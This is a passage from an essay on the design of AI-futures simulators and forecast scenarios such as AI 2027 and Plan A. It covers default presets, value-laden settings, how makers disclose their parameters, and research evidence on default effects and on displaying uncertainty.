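Finally, the maker could have no default and make every user choose. This removes the starting value but keeps any assumptions the options share. All three of Allison and Herzog's presets assume 0.05 attempts a year. They note that counting the secret programmes uncovered since 1991 gives 0.11, or 0.06 if programmes that began before 1991 are excluded. At 0.11, every expected number in the first table would more than double. All three presets also assume that states are no more tempted to try when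 hiding gets easier. This assumption matters most, but a user choosing among the presets would not see it. If temptation can raise the rate of attempts up to fourfold, the figure for Transformative AI rises from 0.40 to 1.44, a bigger increase than from Limited to Transformative AI.

### What makers do now

The AI Futures Model's website offers presets named after the project's own forecasters, each with the parameter values that person chose. Users can therefore see whose judgement they are loading, but they may mistake the model's output for that person's forecast. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's values gave a median of 2029 for an Automated Coder, while he expected 2030. Lifland's values gave late 2030, while he expected mid-2032.

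The forecasters also work together and accept the same equations, so the presets under their names represent a narrower range of views than a visitor might think. One of the model's makers has conceded that they did not prioritise including sceptics with detailed reasons. He added that these sceptics can still enter their own values and get less than a 50% chance of a software-driven intelligence explosion.

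Presets named after rival worldviews are rare. The LeCun and Yudkowsky modes in Stennett's game are the clearest example, and Stennett wrote both. Makers more often name presets after kinds of worlds. In *Technology Future Index*, an interactive dashboard, users start with Walled Gardens, Open Frontiers, State Machine or Wild West, and can then adjust sliders. The dashboard is openly partisan and is introduced as a way to push back on "doomer stories" such as AI 2027.

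Even plain labels can favor one view over another. Epoch AI's interactive takeoff model lets users view Monte Carlo results based on either the standard distribution or an "aggressive" one, which changes how much compute the model requires. The second distribution is aggressive only relative to the standard settings, and someone who holds that view presumably considers it ordinary.

*AI Scenario Simulator* credits its parameters to a long list of sources, including Epoch AI, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, which helps readers check individual values. But a set of values taken from many people may be one that none of them would accept.

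Some makers ask users for their beliefs. *Singularity Possibilities Map* uses about 20 questions to lead users to one of 28 outcomes. *We made a map of the doom debate* introduces a tree of threats in which users set their own probabilities and see where they differ from other people's. The tree's makers wanted a structure that everyone could accept, which they call "worldview independence", and found that this ruled out many designs. *Map of AI Futures*, a flowchart with sliders, colours its outcomes red, yellow or green. Users set the probabilities, but the author has already decided which futures are good. He says on the site that he takes the risk of catastrophe extremely seriously, and he invites others to copy and change the flowchart.

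### The case for neutral presets

1. Many users keep the values that a program loads.
2. Whoever chooses those values therefore influences what users conclude.
3. Nobody gave the maker that influence.
4. A public tool should serve people who disagree about AI.
5. So the maker should choose presets that favour no side.

The evidence for the first premise comes from experiments on default effects, the most famous of which concern organ donation. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked 161 people online whether they would be donors. 42% agreed when they had to opt in, compared with 82% when they had to opt out and 79% when they had to choose without a default. National consent rates differed even more, from 12% in Germany, which had an opt-in system, to 99.98% in Austria, which had an opt-out system.

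Actual donations differed much less. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that an opt-out rule raised the number of donors from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people. Families can still object, and hospitals need the staff and equipment to use the organs. Dallacker and colleagues (2024) followed five countries that switched to an opt-out rule and found no increase in donation rates.

Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies of defaults in a meta-analysis. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, enough to raise the share of people choosing an option from 50% to about 75%. Effects varied a lot between studies and were larger when people saw the default as a recommendation or as something they already had.

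Later estimates are less certain. Mertens and colleagues (2022) reviewed experiments on nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options, and estimated the effect of defaults at about 0.6. But journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. When Maier and colleagues (2022) corrected the same data for this bias, the average effect of all nudges fell from 0.43 to 0.04, and the evidence was inconclusive for the group of nudges that includes defaults. Their correction is also debatable, because publication bias is hard to distinguish from real differences between such varied experiments. Defaults probably do influence people, but the evidence doesn't establish 0.68 as the typical effect.

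Nobody seems to have tested default effects on simulators of AI futures, so how much of this carries over to model settings is a guess. Some of the mechanisms should apply. A user who doesn't know what GATE's FLOP gap fraction should be can't easily improve on 55%, and she will probably take it as expert advice. Other mechanisms look weaker, because moving a slider takes a second and people often open a simulator to try things. Organ donation also shows that leaving a default alone isn't the same as acting on it, and a visitor to a simulator can likewise leave every slider where it was without believing the result.

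The default may matter most to people who never open the program, because a newspaper or a screenshot will usually show them the default result. A maker could easily measure the default's effect on visitors by loading a random preset for each one and asking for their own forecast at the end.

Even if the first two premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a compromise preset also influences users. If the maker in the example loaded the average of the two doubling times, users who kept it would come to believe in a 27% reduction that both camps reject. The third premise is also weaker for some tools than for others. People who open the AI Futures Model may well want to know what Kokotajlo thinks, whereas someone using a government's simulator has more reason to expect it not to promote one official's opinion. Serving people who disagree may also require several presets instead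 of one that offends nobody.

Neutrality can also produce false balance. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as Bias*, found that about half the articles they sampled from leading American newspapers gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes of global warming, long after climate scientists had largely agreed on the human contribution. Experts have no such agreement about takeoff speed or alignment, so treating competing views equally is easier to defend on those questions. But a preset in which today's AI cannot do an hour-long coding task would be factually wrong, even if many people wanted it included.

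The remaining argument gives a maker good reason not to build her own views, undisclosed, into a tool she offers to everyone, but it doesn't show that a neutral setting exists for her to use instead.

### Plan A, an openly normative scenario

The AI Futures Project has tried both approaches. *AI 2027* was a forecast, and Lifland told AXRP that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. The sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, describes what the team thinks should happen and is presented as "a recommendation, not a prediction".

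In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to slow down and let each other inspect their data centres. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI that roughly matches the best human experts and use it to work on alignment. Superintelligence arrives in 2040. Growth stays extremely fast throughout. According to a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036 or 2037.

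Plan A mixes wishes with predictions. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, explains that the plan assumes America makes only good choices but has other countries behave naturally and cheat when it suits them. The American president's offer to China is therefore a wish, while China's acceptance is a prediction, as is the estimate that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips. A critic can't fault the offer because a real president probably wouldn't make it, but would have a serious objection to the plan if China would refuse.

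The interview summary also reports that Plan A's makers think there is a 5–20% chance that it or something like it happens, and that Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even then. These figures imply only a 4–17% chance that the world follows such a plan and avoids catastrophe. Readers who see them are unlikely to mistake the story for a forecast.

Because Plan A is openly a recommendation, readers immediately argued for other plans. The document sketches four, which Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* lists as sabotaging China (Plan B), giving up some of America's lead for safety (Plan C), racing at full speed (Plan D) and halting indefinitely (Plan S). In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of Plan A's makers said that Plan S "might even be better". A reader who preferred Plan S suspected that the underlying disagreement was about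 how hard alignment is. If so, the two may want much the same future but disagree about a fact, and a simulator could represent that fact with a parameter.

Plan A was open about its aim, but it did not state all its assumptions. One admirer pointed out that it assumes political leaders will accept the idea of a race to superintelligence by 2028. He also thought a government takeover of the AI companies was far too likely to leave out, and he asked for at least a list of the political assumptions.

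The rival plans also got less detail and ambiguous endings, their writer said. Readers will tend to prefer a full story that ends well to sketches with unclear endings, whatever the merits of the plans. Tone can have a similar effect. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, says the plan's "vibes" suggest that handing control to AI will go well, although its authors avoid calling the decision wise.

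Semafor described the project as advocating a pause and said its plan, Plan A, read a bit like a fairy tale. Kokotajlo replied that the goal was careful analysis, not persuasion. Both descriptions can be accurate, because someone can assume that a government adopts a plan and then analyse carefully how it would work. The fairy-tale complaint is a stronger objection to using Plan A to persuade officials than to using it as a standard of comparison. Astral Codex Ten reports that Plan A is meant for the second use, as a "floor" that politicians' own proposals have to beat.

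### The case for openly value-laden presets

1. No preset is free of judgement.
2. Users can contest a judgement more easily if they can see it.
3. A coherent worldview tells users more than an average of several.
4. So makers should offer presets that openly express a view or an aim.

All presets involve value judgements, but some are more partisan than others. Choosing which years of METR's data to use is a less partisan judgement than assuming that America makes only good choices. A designer who says that everything is value-laden may be using that as an excuse not to look for better evidence.

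The debate about Plan A supports the second premise, since people quickly found its main assumptions and argued about them. But a judgement can still influence people who know it is there. Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) gave people hypothetical end-of-life care forms with one option already selected. Telling them about the default and its possible effect on their choices barely weakened that effect. Labelling presets "optimist's settings" helps users who want to argue with them, but may do little for users who run the simulation without examining its settings.

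The third premise matters most for simulations. A person's full set of values preserves the links between parameters, which averaging each parameter separately can destroy. Even with a single parameter, an average can give an answer that nobody believes, as in the split over doubling times.

A preset meant to represent a worldview can also caricature it. Makers usually understand their own position better than their opponents' and enjoy writing it more, so users of an opponent's preset may mostly learn what its maker thinks of her opponents. For example, someone who expects a fast takeoff might write a "sceptic" preset that just slows everything down, although many sceptics expect rapid progress in the laboratory and slow adoption outside it.

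Presets named after views also encourage users to choose the view they already hold, as the worlds in Stennett's game do. Users may then leave more confident without having learned anything about AI. The maker can reduce this risk by showing the results of the user's chosen policy under every preset at once.

A simulation can also present advocacy as modelling. *Technology Future Index* openly takes a side, but its introduction also promises "more realistic scenario planning", and users can't check that promise by moving its sliders. A useful test for any openly partisan simulation is whether plausible settings can produce a result its maker dislikes. Plan A partly passes, since Kokotajlo still gives it a 15% risk of catastrophe, although the story ends well. If no plausible setting produces an unwelcome result, the simulation may still illustrate a view well, but running it provides no evidence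 for that view.

### Designs in between

A simulator can offer several presets and no default. In Johnson and Goldstein's organ donation study, 79% of participants agreed to be donors when the form had no default, which suggests that people can make a considered choice when a form requires one. But they were answering a question about their own wishes, and most visitors to a simulator have no view on doubling times. Marketing experiments have found that people who are unsure often take the middle of three options, which here would be Disruptive AI. Offering an even number of presets in random order should reduce this effect. The Centre for Future Generations shows its five scenarios as cards that readers click on, so no scenario is preselected, although Plateau comes first. Offering presets without a default suits written scenarios and simple models, but in a model with 30 parameters, users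 will still rely on whatever the presets have in common.

**Inviting people to write presets for their own views** is the best protection against caricature. When Greenblatt asked for GATE presets closer to his views, Epoch AI could have invited him to write one. But a model's equations limit the views a preset can express. GATE's sliders didn't go low enough for Benzell, so a preset under his name would have misrepresented him. The model's maker should therefore ask each contributor whether the result resembles their own forecast, and print the difference if it doesn't. On the AI Futures Model's website, that would mean showing Kokotajlo's forecast of 2030 next to the 2029 that his parameters gave. The maker will also have to look for contributors, because people who think the whole exercise is misguided are unlikely to volunteer.

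**Separate settings for facts and values.** Users first choose what they think will happen and then, on another screen, what they care about. The proliferation simulator has only the first kind of setting, so it can't say whether the moonshot is worth its cost. One value parameter would be enough for a rough answer, namely how many times worse an undetected attempt is than the cost of the moonshot. The programme is worth paying for if that number is above 1 divided by the number of attempts it prevents:

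| Preset | Attempts prevented | Worth it if an attempt is worse than the cost by | Attempts prevented if states respond to opportunity | Worth it if an attempt is worse than the cost by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 0.17 | 6 times | 0.17 | 6 times |
| Disruptive AI | 0.13 | 8 times | 0.23 | 4 times |
| Transformative AI | 0.015 | 67 times | 0.54 | 2 times |

If states ignore the opportunity, someone who thinks an undetected attempt is ten times as bad as the moonshot's cost should pay for the moonshot in the first two worlds but not in the third. If states respond to the opportunity, she should pay in all three, and most willingly in the third. Allison and Herzog stress that the moonshot works poorly with Transformative AI, where it removes 37.5% of undetected attempts even when states respond. But that world has so many attempts that the moonshot still prevents more there than in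 either of the others. Allison and Herzog may still be right to prefer controls on AI, because slowing AI from the Transformative to the Disruptive rate would prevent 1.08 attempts, twice as many as the moonshot would, if governments could do it.

Two officials who disagree about the moonshot can use such a table to see whether they differ about how fast AI will improve, how states will behave or how bad a secret weapons programme would be. They could not tell which if they had only a single preset called "cautious" or "optimistic". The separation is never complete, because someone had to decide to count undetected attempts. A user who worries more about a war over a programme that inspectors detect has no setting for that on either screen.

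## Telling users what a model assumes

Users can dispute a preset only if they can find out what is in it. A model is accessible if users can get its equations, code and parameter values. It is legible if they can find and understand the assumptions that matter, and contestable if they can change those assumptions and see the effect on the result.

Anyone could download AI 2027's timelines model, and its code was only about 300 lines long, but the model was not very easy to understand. In *The practical value of flawed models*, a blogger recalls setting the chance of faster-than-exponential growth to almost zero because it looked suspicious. But the blogger didn't notice how odd the curve was, or find several other problems that titotal later described.

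titotal missed something too. The critique at first accused the write-up of leaving out a parameter, the date when AI would reach the target score on RE-Bench, which titotal had spotted only in one small graph among about 20. titotal withdrew the charge after the forecasters pointed out the mistake. If someone studying the model that closely could misread what the write-up disclosed, most visitors had little chance.

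GATE's website has sliders and a brief description of each parameter, but Epoch AI explains the values only in a separate technical paper. A user can therefore change the FLOP gap fraction without learning why it was set to 55%.

The reader who found the AI Futures Model's parameters overwhelming also had trouble with its equations. The website put them behind drop-down menus and had no single list of equations or symbols. The reader asked a language model to compile one, but the list left some terms undefined. The reader needed about an hour's conversation with two members of the team to clear things up, and few users can get that kind of help. One of the developers replied that people want very different formats, which is a good reason to offer a one-page summary as well as the full explanation.

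### What SimCity taught its players

In the computer game SimCity, the player is a mayor who sets taxes, zones land and builds roads and railways. The program calculates how the city responds, using assumptions that the player can neither see nor change. In his 1994 essay *Seductions of Sim*, the sociologist Paul Starr worried that players absorb these assumptions by learning to win, without asking whether they are true. Starr, who had advised the Clinton White House on health reform, was harsher about SimHealth, a game about American health reform. He thought it misdescribed the rival proposals too badly for anyone to use it to judge them.

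Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, met a player who fitted Starr's description. Marcia, a tenth-grader, had a list of useful rules for SimCity, including that raising taxes always leads to riots. Turkle noticed that Marcia had no way to tell this rule of the game apart from how real cities behave, or to ask how someone might have written it differently.

In *Seeing Through Computers* (1997), Turkle described three responses to simulation. People can accept simulations on their own terms, which she called simulation resignation, or reject them as far as possible, which she called simulation denial. She preferred a third response, which is to learn to tell better simulations from worse ones and to build simulations that help users challenge the assumptions built into them. Someone who repeats a date from the AI Futures Model without asking where it came from is resigned in Turkle's sense,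 and someone who dismisses all such models because one had bugs is in denial. titotal's critique is a good example of the third response because it examined the model in detail and drew other curves through the same data.

Marcia could change the tax rate, which is a policy, but not the effect of taxes on riots, which is an assumption. Sliders in AI simulators often let users change assumptions, which is an improvement. They can still mislead users, who may assume that anything without a slider is settled. Users may also move one slider when a sensible change would involve two, such as the growth pattern and the time horizon required of an Automated Coder. Designers can help by putting policies and assumptions in separate panels and showing, next to each slider, the sources of its default and limits and which other settings are usually changed with it.

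### A sample entry for one parameter

The simplest form of disclosure is a table that lists each parameter and where its value came from. The most important parameters deserve fuller entries. The example below covers the parameter that makes time horizons grow faster than exponentially in the AI Futures Model. Most of its details come from the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* and the project's December 2025 results.

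| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Parameter | Progress needed for each doubling of the 80% time horizon, relative to the doubling before |
| Value | 0.92 (Lifland's median, December 2025) |
| Meaning | Each doubling needs 8% less progress than the last, in orders of magnitude of effective compute; at 1, growth is exponential |
| Range of rival values | 0.70 to 1 |
| Source | Judgement, with a rough check against past horizons, which 0.70 fits badly |
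| Effect on progress needed | Ten doublings need 7.1 times as much progress as the first one alone; 3.2 times at 0.70 and 10 times at 1 |
| Effect on the date | With Kokotajlo's December settings, exponential growth moves the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034 |
| Linked parameters | Present doubling time; horizon required of an Automated Coder |
| Who disagrees | titotal sees little evidence for any curve of this kind; METR's own extrapolation used 1; Lifland thinks the formula too steep for short tasks relative to long ones |
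| What could change it | Measured 80% horizons in 2027, if METR's tasks are long enough |
| History | Fixed at 0.90 in April 2025; became a range in May 2025 |

The effects and the disagreements are the most useful rows, and makers usually leave them out. A user who sees "judgement" in the source row still doesn't know whether the assumption matters. She can see that it does from the five-year delay in the effects row, and she can use the names in the disagreements row to find the opposing arguments. The range here covers values that somebody has defended or tried, which is different from the distribution that the Monte Carlo simulation draws from. A complete entry would include both, because a gap between them shows which views the simulation leaves out.

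Thirty entries of this length would bring back the original problem. A sensitivity analysis can identify the five or so parameters that need a full entry, and the others can have one line each.

### Standards from other fields

Ecologists and social scientists had similar trouble with agent-based models, which simulate many individuals, such as animals or households, to see what emerges. Modellers described their work in different ways, so readers struggled to compare models or rebuild them. In 2006 Volker Grimm and 27 colleagues proposed a standard called ODD, for Overview, Design concepts, Details. An ODD description now covers seven elements in a fixed order: the model's purpose and the patterns it should reproduce, its entities and variables, the sequence of steps, the design concepts, the starting conditions, the input data and the submodels.

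ODD would have helped with AI 2027's timelines model. The write-up described the faster curve in a sentence and gave almost no equations, so titotal had to work out the formula. A full ODD description would have included that formula in its section on submodels, and its sequence of steps would have shown that AI speeds up research in every run, including those labelled exponential.

An ODD description explains what a model does but gives readers little help in deciding whether to trust the model. TRACE, a companion standard, records how modellers built and tested a model. Its eight elements include data quality, the reasons for the main design choices, checks that the code does what its makers intended, sensitivity analysis, and comparison with data not used to build the model. The AI Futures Project concedes in its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* that it would have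 found the bug in its research multiplier if it had tested the model on past data before publishing. A TRACE document has a heading for that test, so a missing test would be hard to overlook.

Critics need both a model's description and its code, because the description is easier to read but only the code shows what the computer calculated. A well-documented model may still lack public code. Marco Janssen (2017) reviewed 2,367 articles on agent-based models published between 1990 and 2014, and found that only about 10% made the code available. AI 2027 made its code public but described its model in little detail.

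### The model's date and the author's date

In April 2025, Lifland had at least three dates for the arrival of a superhuman coder. A single run of the simpler method, with every parameter at its median and the faster curve, gave January 2027. The median of all the Monte Carlo runs was August 2027, and his own forecast was 2030. "Lifland's date" could mean any of them. The AI Futures Project later published a table with separate rows for model outputs and "all-things-considered" forecasts, which are what the forecasters believe after allowing for everything the model leaves out.

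In December 2025, Lifland adjusted the new model's results as follows:

| | Model with his parameters | His own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder, median | late 2030 | mid-2032 |
| Automated Coder, 90th percentile | 2062 | 2085 |
| Superintelligence within 1 year of it | 26% | 30% |
| Superintelligence within 3 years of it | 43% | 60% |

He moved the date later mainly because the model might contain undiscovered mistakes and left out a possible shortage of data. He made takeoff faster because the model also left out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy, and a possible shift to research that needs less compute. A general warning that the model "may be too optimistic" would have hidden that his two adjustments go in opposite directions.

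Modelers can best show such adjustments in a short list that starts with the model's result, gives the size of and reason for each adjustment, and ends with the forecast. Lifland came close by publishing a supplement that listed all the adjustments he had considered. The forecast should also appear on the chart, with a date, because people share charts without the text around them.

Some reasons are hard to disclose. Kokotajlo pushed his own dates back by a year, but added that he had private information suggesting somewhat shorter timelines and expected to revise his view within a few months. Readers could not check this information, but they learned that it existed and which way it pointed, which is much better than an unexplained change later.

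When a modeller adjusts a result by hand, the rest of the model doesn't update to match. In the AI Futures Model, a later Automated Coder tends to mean a slower takeoff, since compute is growing more slowly by then. Lifland moved the date by a year and a half, but the 43% he started from was still based on the earlier dates. If the reason for an adjustment is specific, such as a shortage of data, the modeller should try to make it a parameter. The user can then change it, and the model recalculates everything that depends on it.

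A model can't include undiscovered mistakes as an ordinary parameter, because nobody knows how they would affect the result. But forecasters can record how well their allowances for such mistakes worked. Lifland's April 2025 forecast of 2030 was later than the model's partly because he suspected errors, and corrections then moved the simpler method's median to November 2029. This supports his allowance, although it doesn't show that 2030 is correct.

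If a forecaster publishes both the model's date and their own adjusted date in advance, other people can score the two separately and find out whether the adjustments improve on the model. Adjustments announced afterwards would let the forecaster claim success whichever date turned out to be right.

### The graph that did not come from the model

AI 2027's website included a graph of METR's time horizons with a curve that rose to a superhuman coder in March 2027. According to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier. But the timelines model used 10%, and no run of the model had produced the curve. Lifland planned to replace it with a real run before publication but ran out of time. titotal also found that the first version gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15, and left out the two oldest systems, whose horizons fitted the curve badly. The forecasters said those horizons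 were too short to mean much.

The graph mattered more once members of the team plotted new AI systems on it. The blogger Scott Alexander, who had rewritten the AI 2027 story to make it more engaging, wrote that OpenAI's latest models had landed on "the faster curve we predicted". Kokotajlo was more careful, calling the data consistent with the prediction but "way too early to call". titotal objected that people would judge the forecast by a curve it had not generated, and another reader called the graph deceptive.

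Well after the critique, the AI Futures Project discovered that the curve did not match its caption. A bug had applied the 15% to each doubling of the logarithm of the horizon instead of each doubling of the horizon. The project apologised and published a revised graph that shows the original curve alongside real runs of the model. It also rewrote the explanation and added a notice that the timelines forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". Lifland had hesitated to add such a notice in June because he feared it would lead some readers to dismiss a forecast he considered informative.

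The project still thinks titotal overstated the problem. In its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, it points out that it used the caption to describe the intended method, not to claim that the model had generated the curve. It adds that the curve was higher in 2025 than the model's typical path to a superhuman coder in March 2027. The new systems would have looked like stronger evidence for short timelines if compared with that path, so the mistake made the project's case look weaker.

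The project may be right about the direction of the error, but readers couldn't have known this, and no one can test a model using an illustration it didn't produce. The team had also chosen the curve's settings so that it reached a superhuman coder at roughly the right time for the story. A few points near the early part of the curve were therefore weak evidence about 2027, as Kokotajlo's caution implied. The caption could have prevented most of the dispute by stating in one line whether the curve was a single run, a median of many runs or a sketch, and which version and settings it used.

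### Change logs, reviewers and bounties

Lifland updated the timelines model in May 2025, and the new version appeared on the website in June without an announcement. By then titotal had written most of a critique of the model and had to discuss both versions. Lifland apologised for making the change quietly. A change log avoids this problem if each entry gives the date, the old and new values, the reason and the effect on the result. Kokotajlo's April 2026 update gives most of this information for the main parameters, and Kokotajlo says the team tentatively plans to publish an update every quarter. Version numbers also help, because "the AI Futures Model predicts 2029" could be true of one version and false of the next.

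Outside reviewers can catch mistakes before release, but the number of reviewers shows little about how much they checked. AI 2027 reported that hundreds of people had reviewed its text. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus received the full draft website and, by his own account, read a little piece of it. A more useful statement would name the people who ran the code, list what they tested and link to their objections.

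The AI Futures Project also advertised payments for good criticism. It paid $500 each to titotal and Peter Johnson, whose reports led to most of the corrections that moved the simpler method's median by more than two years. Almost a million people had visited the website within a few weeks of its release, before these corrections were made, so offering the payments before release would have let more of them see a corrected version.

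Bounties work best for clear mistakes, such as a bug. The project paid titotal but rejected most of the critique, including the objection to faster-than-exponential growth, which is a matter of judgement. The project also decided what counted as a mistake itself. The ERROR programme, based at the University of Bern, pays independent reviewers to look for errors in published papers, with larger bonuses for more serious ones. A modeller could also pay her critics to write the "who disagrees" row for her most important parameters, since that row is useful even if she rejects their arguments.

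### Does disclosure work?

Trials in other fields suggest that a good display of uncertainty can improve decisions. Fernandes and colleagues (2018) asked people to decide when to leave for a bus and paid them according to how well they chose. Some saw a single predicted arrival time, and others saw a quantile dotplot, in which each of 50 dots stands for an equally likely arrival time. People who saw the dots earned 97% of the best possible payoff on average, about 5 percentage points more than those who saw the single time.

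Lifland's December forecast would be easy to show this way. With ten dots, one would fall before mid-2027, four between then and mid-2032, four between mid-2032 and 2085, and one after that. A reader can see that late dates are a serious possibility, which "median mid-2032" doesn't convey. The benefit may be smaller for Automated Coders than for buses, though, because people choosing a bus get quick feedback and already understand what is being predicted.

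Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces public trust, as modellers sometimes fear. Their five experiments involved 5,780 people, and one ran on the BBC News website. Giving a numerical range lowered trust in the number and its source only slightly, if at all. Vague verbal statements of uncertainty lowered trust more. This counts against Lifland's reason for hesitating over a disclaimer, although a range around an official statistic is a much milder admission than telling readers that a forecast depends on intuition.

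Written scenarios often use words such as "likely" instead of numbers. Budescu and colleagues (2014) found that people in 24 countries interpreted the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's probability terms as less extreme than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside each term brought their interpretations closer to the intended meaning.

These displays show only the uncertainty that a modeller has included. AI 2027's original runs used a fixed 10% reduction, so even a perfect dotplot of them would have shown no uncertainty about that figure.

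Evidence on disclosing how a model works is less encouraging. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with 3,800 people who estimated New York apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Some could see how the model weighed each feature, and others saw only its estimate. Seeing how a simple model worked helped people predict its estimates. But people who saw a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with. Showing how a model works can therefore make people less critical of it, which supports putting a few important assumptions first.

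Disclosure can also change how the discloser behaves. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had advisers help people estimate the value of coins in a jar, and paid some advisers more when the estimates were too high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more than those who didn't, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. A modeller who has added a disclaimer may likewise feel freer to make bold claims elsewhere, though nobody has shown this for simulations.

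Climate simulators are the closest comparison. En-ROADS, from the nonprofit Climate Interactive and MIT, lets users move sliders for policies such as a carbon price and immediately see the effect on global temperature. A separate panel lets them change assumptions, such as how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. A related model, C-ROADS, is used in a role-playing game called World Climate, in which participants negotiate emissions cuts and then see how much warming their pledges would prevent.

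Rooney-Varga and colleagues (2018) surveyed 2,042 participants in World Climate before and after 39 sessions in eight countries. Afterwards, participants knew more about climate change, felt more urgency and hope, and were more inclined to act. Greater urgency was associated with a stronger intention to act, but greater knowledge was not. The study had no control group, so some of the change may have come from the discussion, or from participants guessing what the organisers hoped to hear.

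Those results show that a simulator can engage and motivate people, but not that participants could name the model's main assumptions or would have noticed a wrong one. People can be thoroughly engaged with a simulation without questioning its assumptions, as Marcia was with SimCity. The same increase in urgency from an AI simulator would be good news only if the simulator's assumptions were sound.

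Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial for simulators of AI futures, testing whether users find the important assumptions, understand them or change their minds after altering them. Such a trial would be cheap. A researcher could give everyone the same small model with one badly wrong parameter, such as a doubling time of 6 days instead of 6 months. One group would get only the result, another a full parameter table, a third sliders, and a fourth short entries for the parameters that matter most. The researcher would record how many people in each group found the mistake and how far the faulty result moved their forecasts. The trial would also need a version with nothing wrong, because otherwise a format that makes people distrust every model would look like a success.
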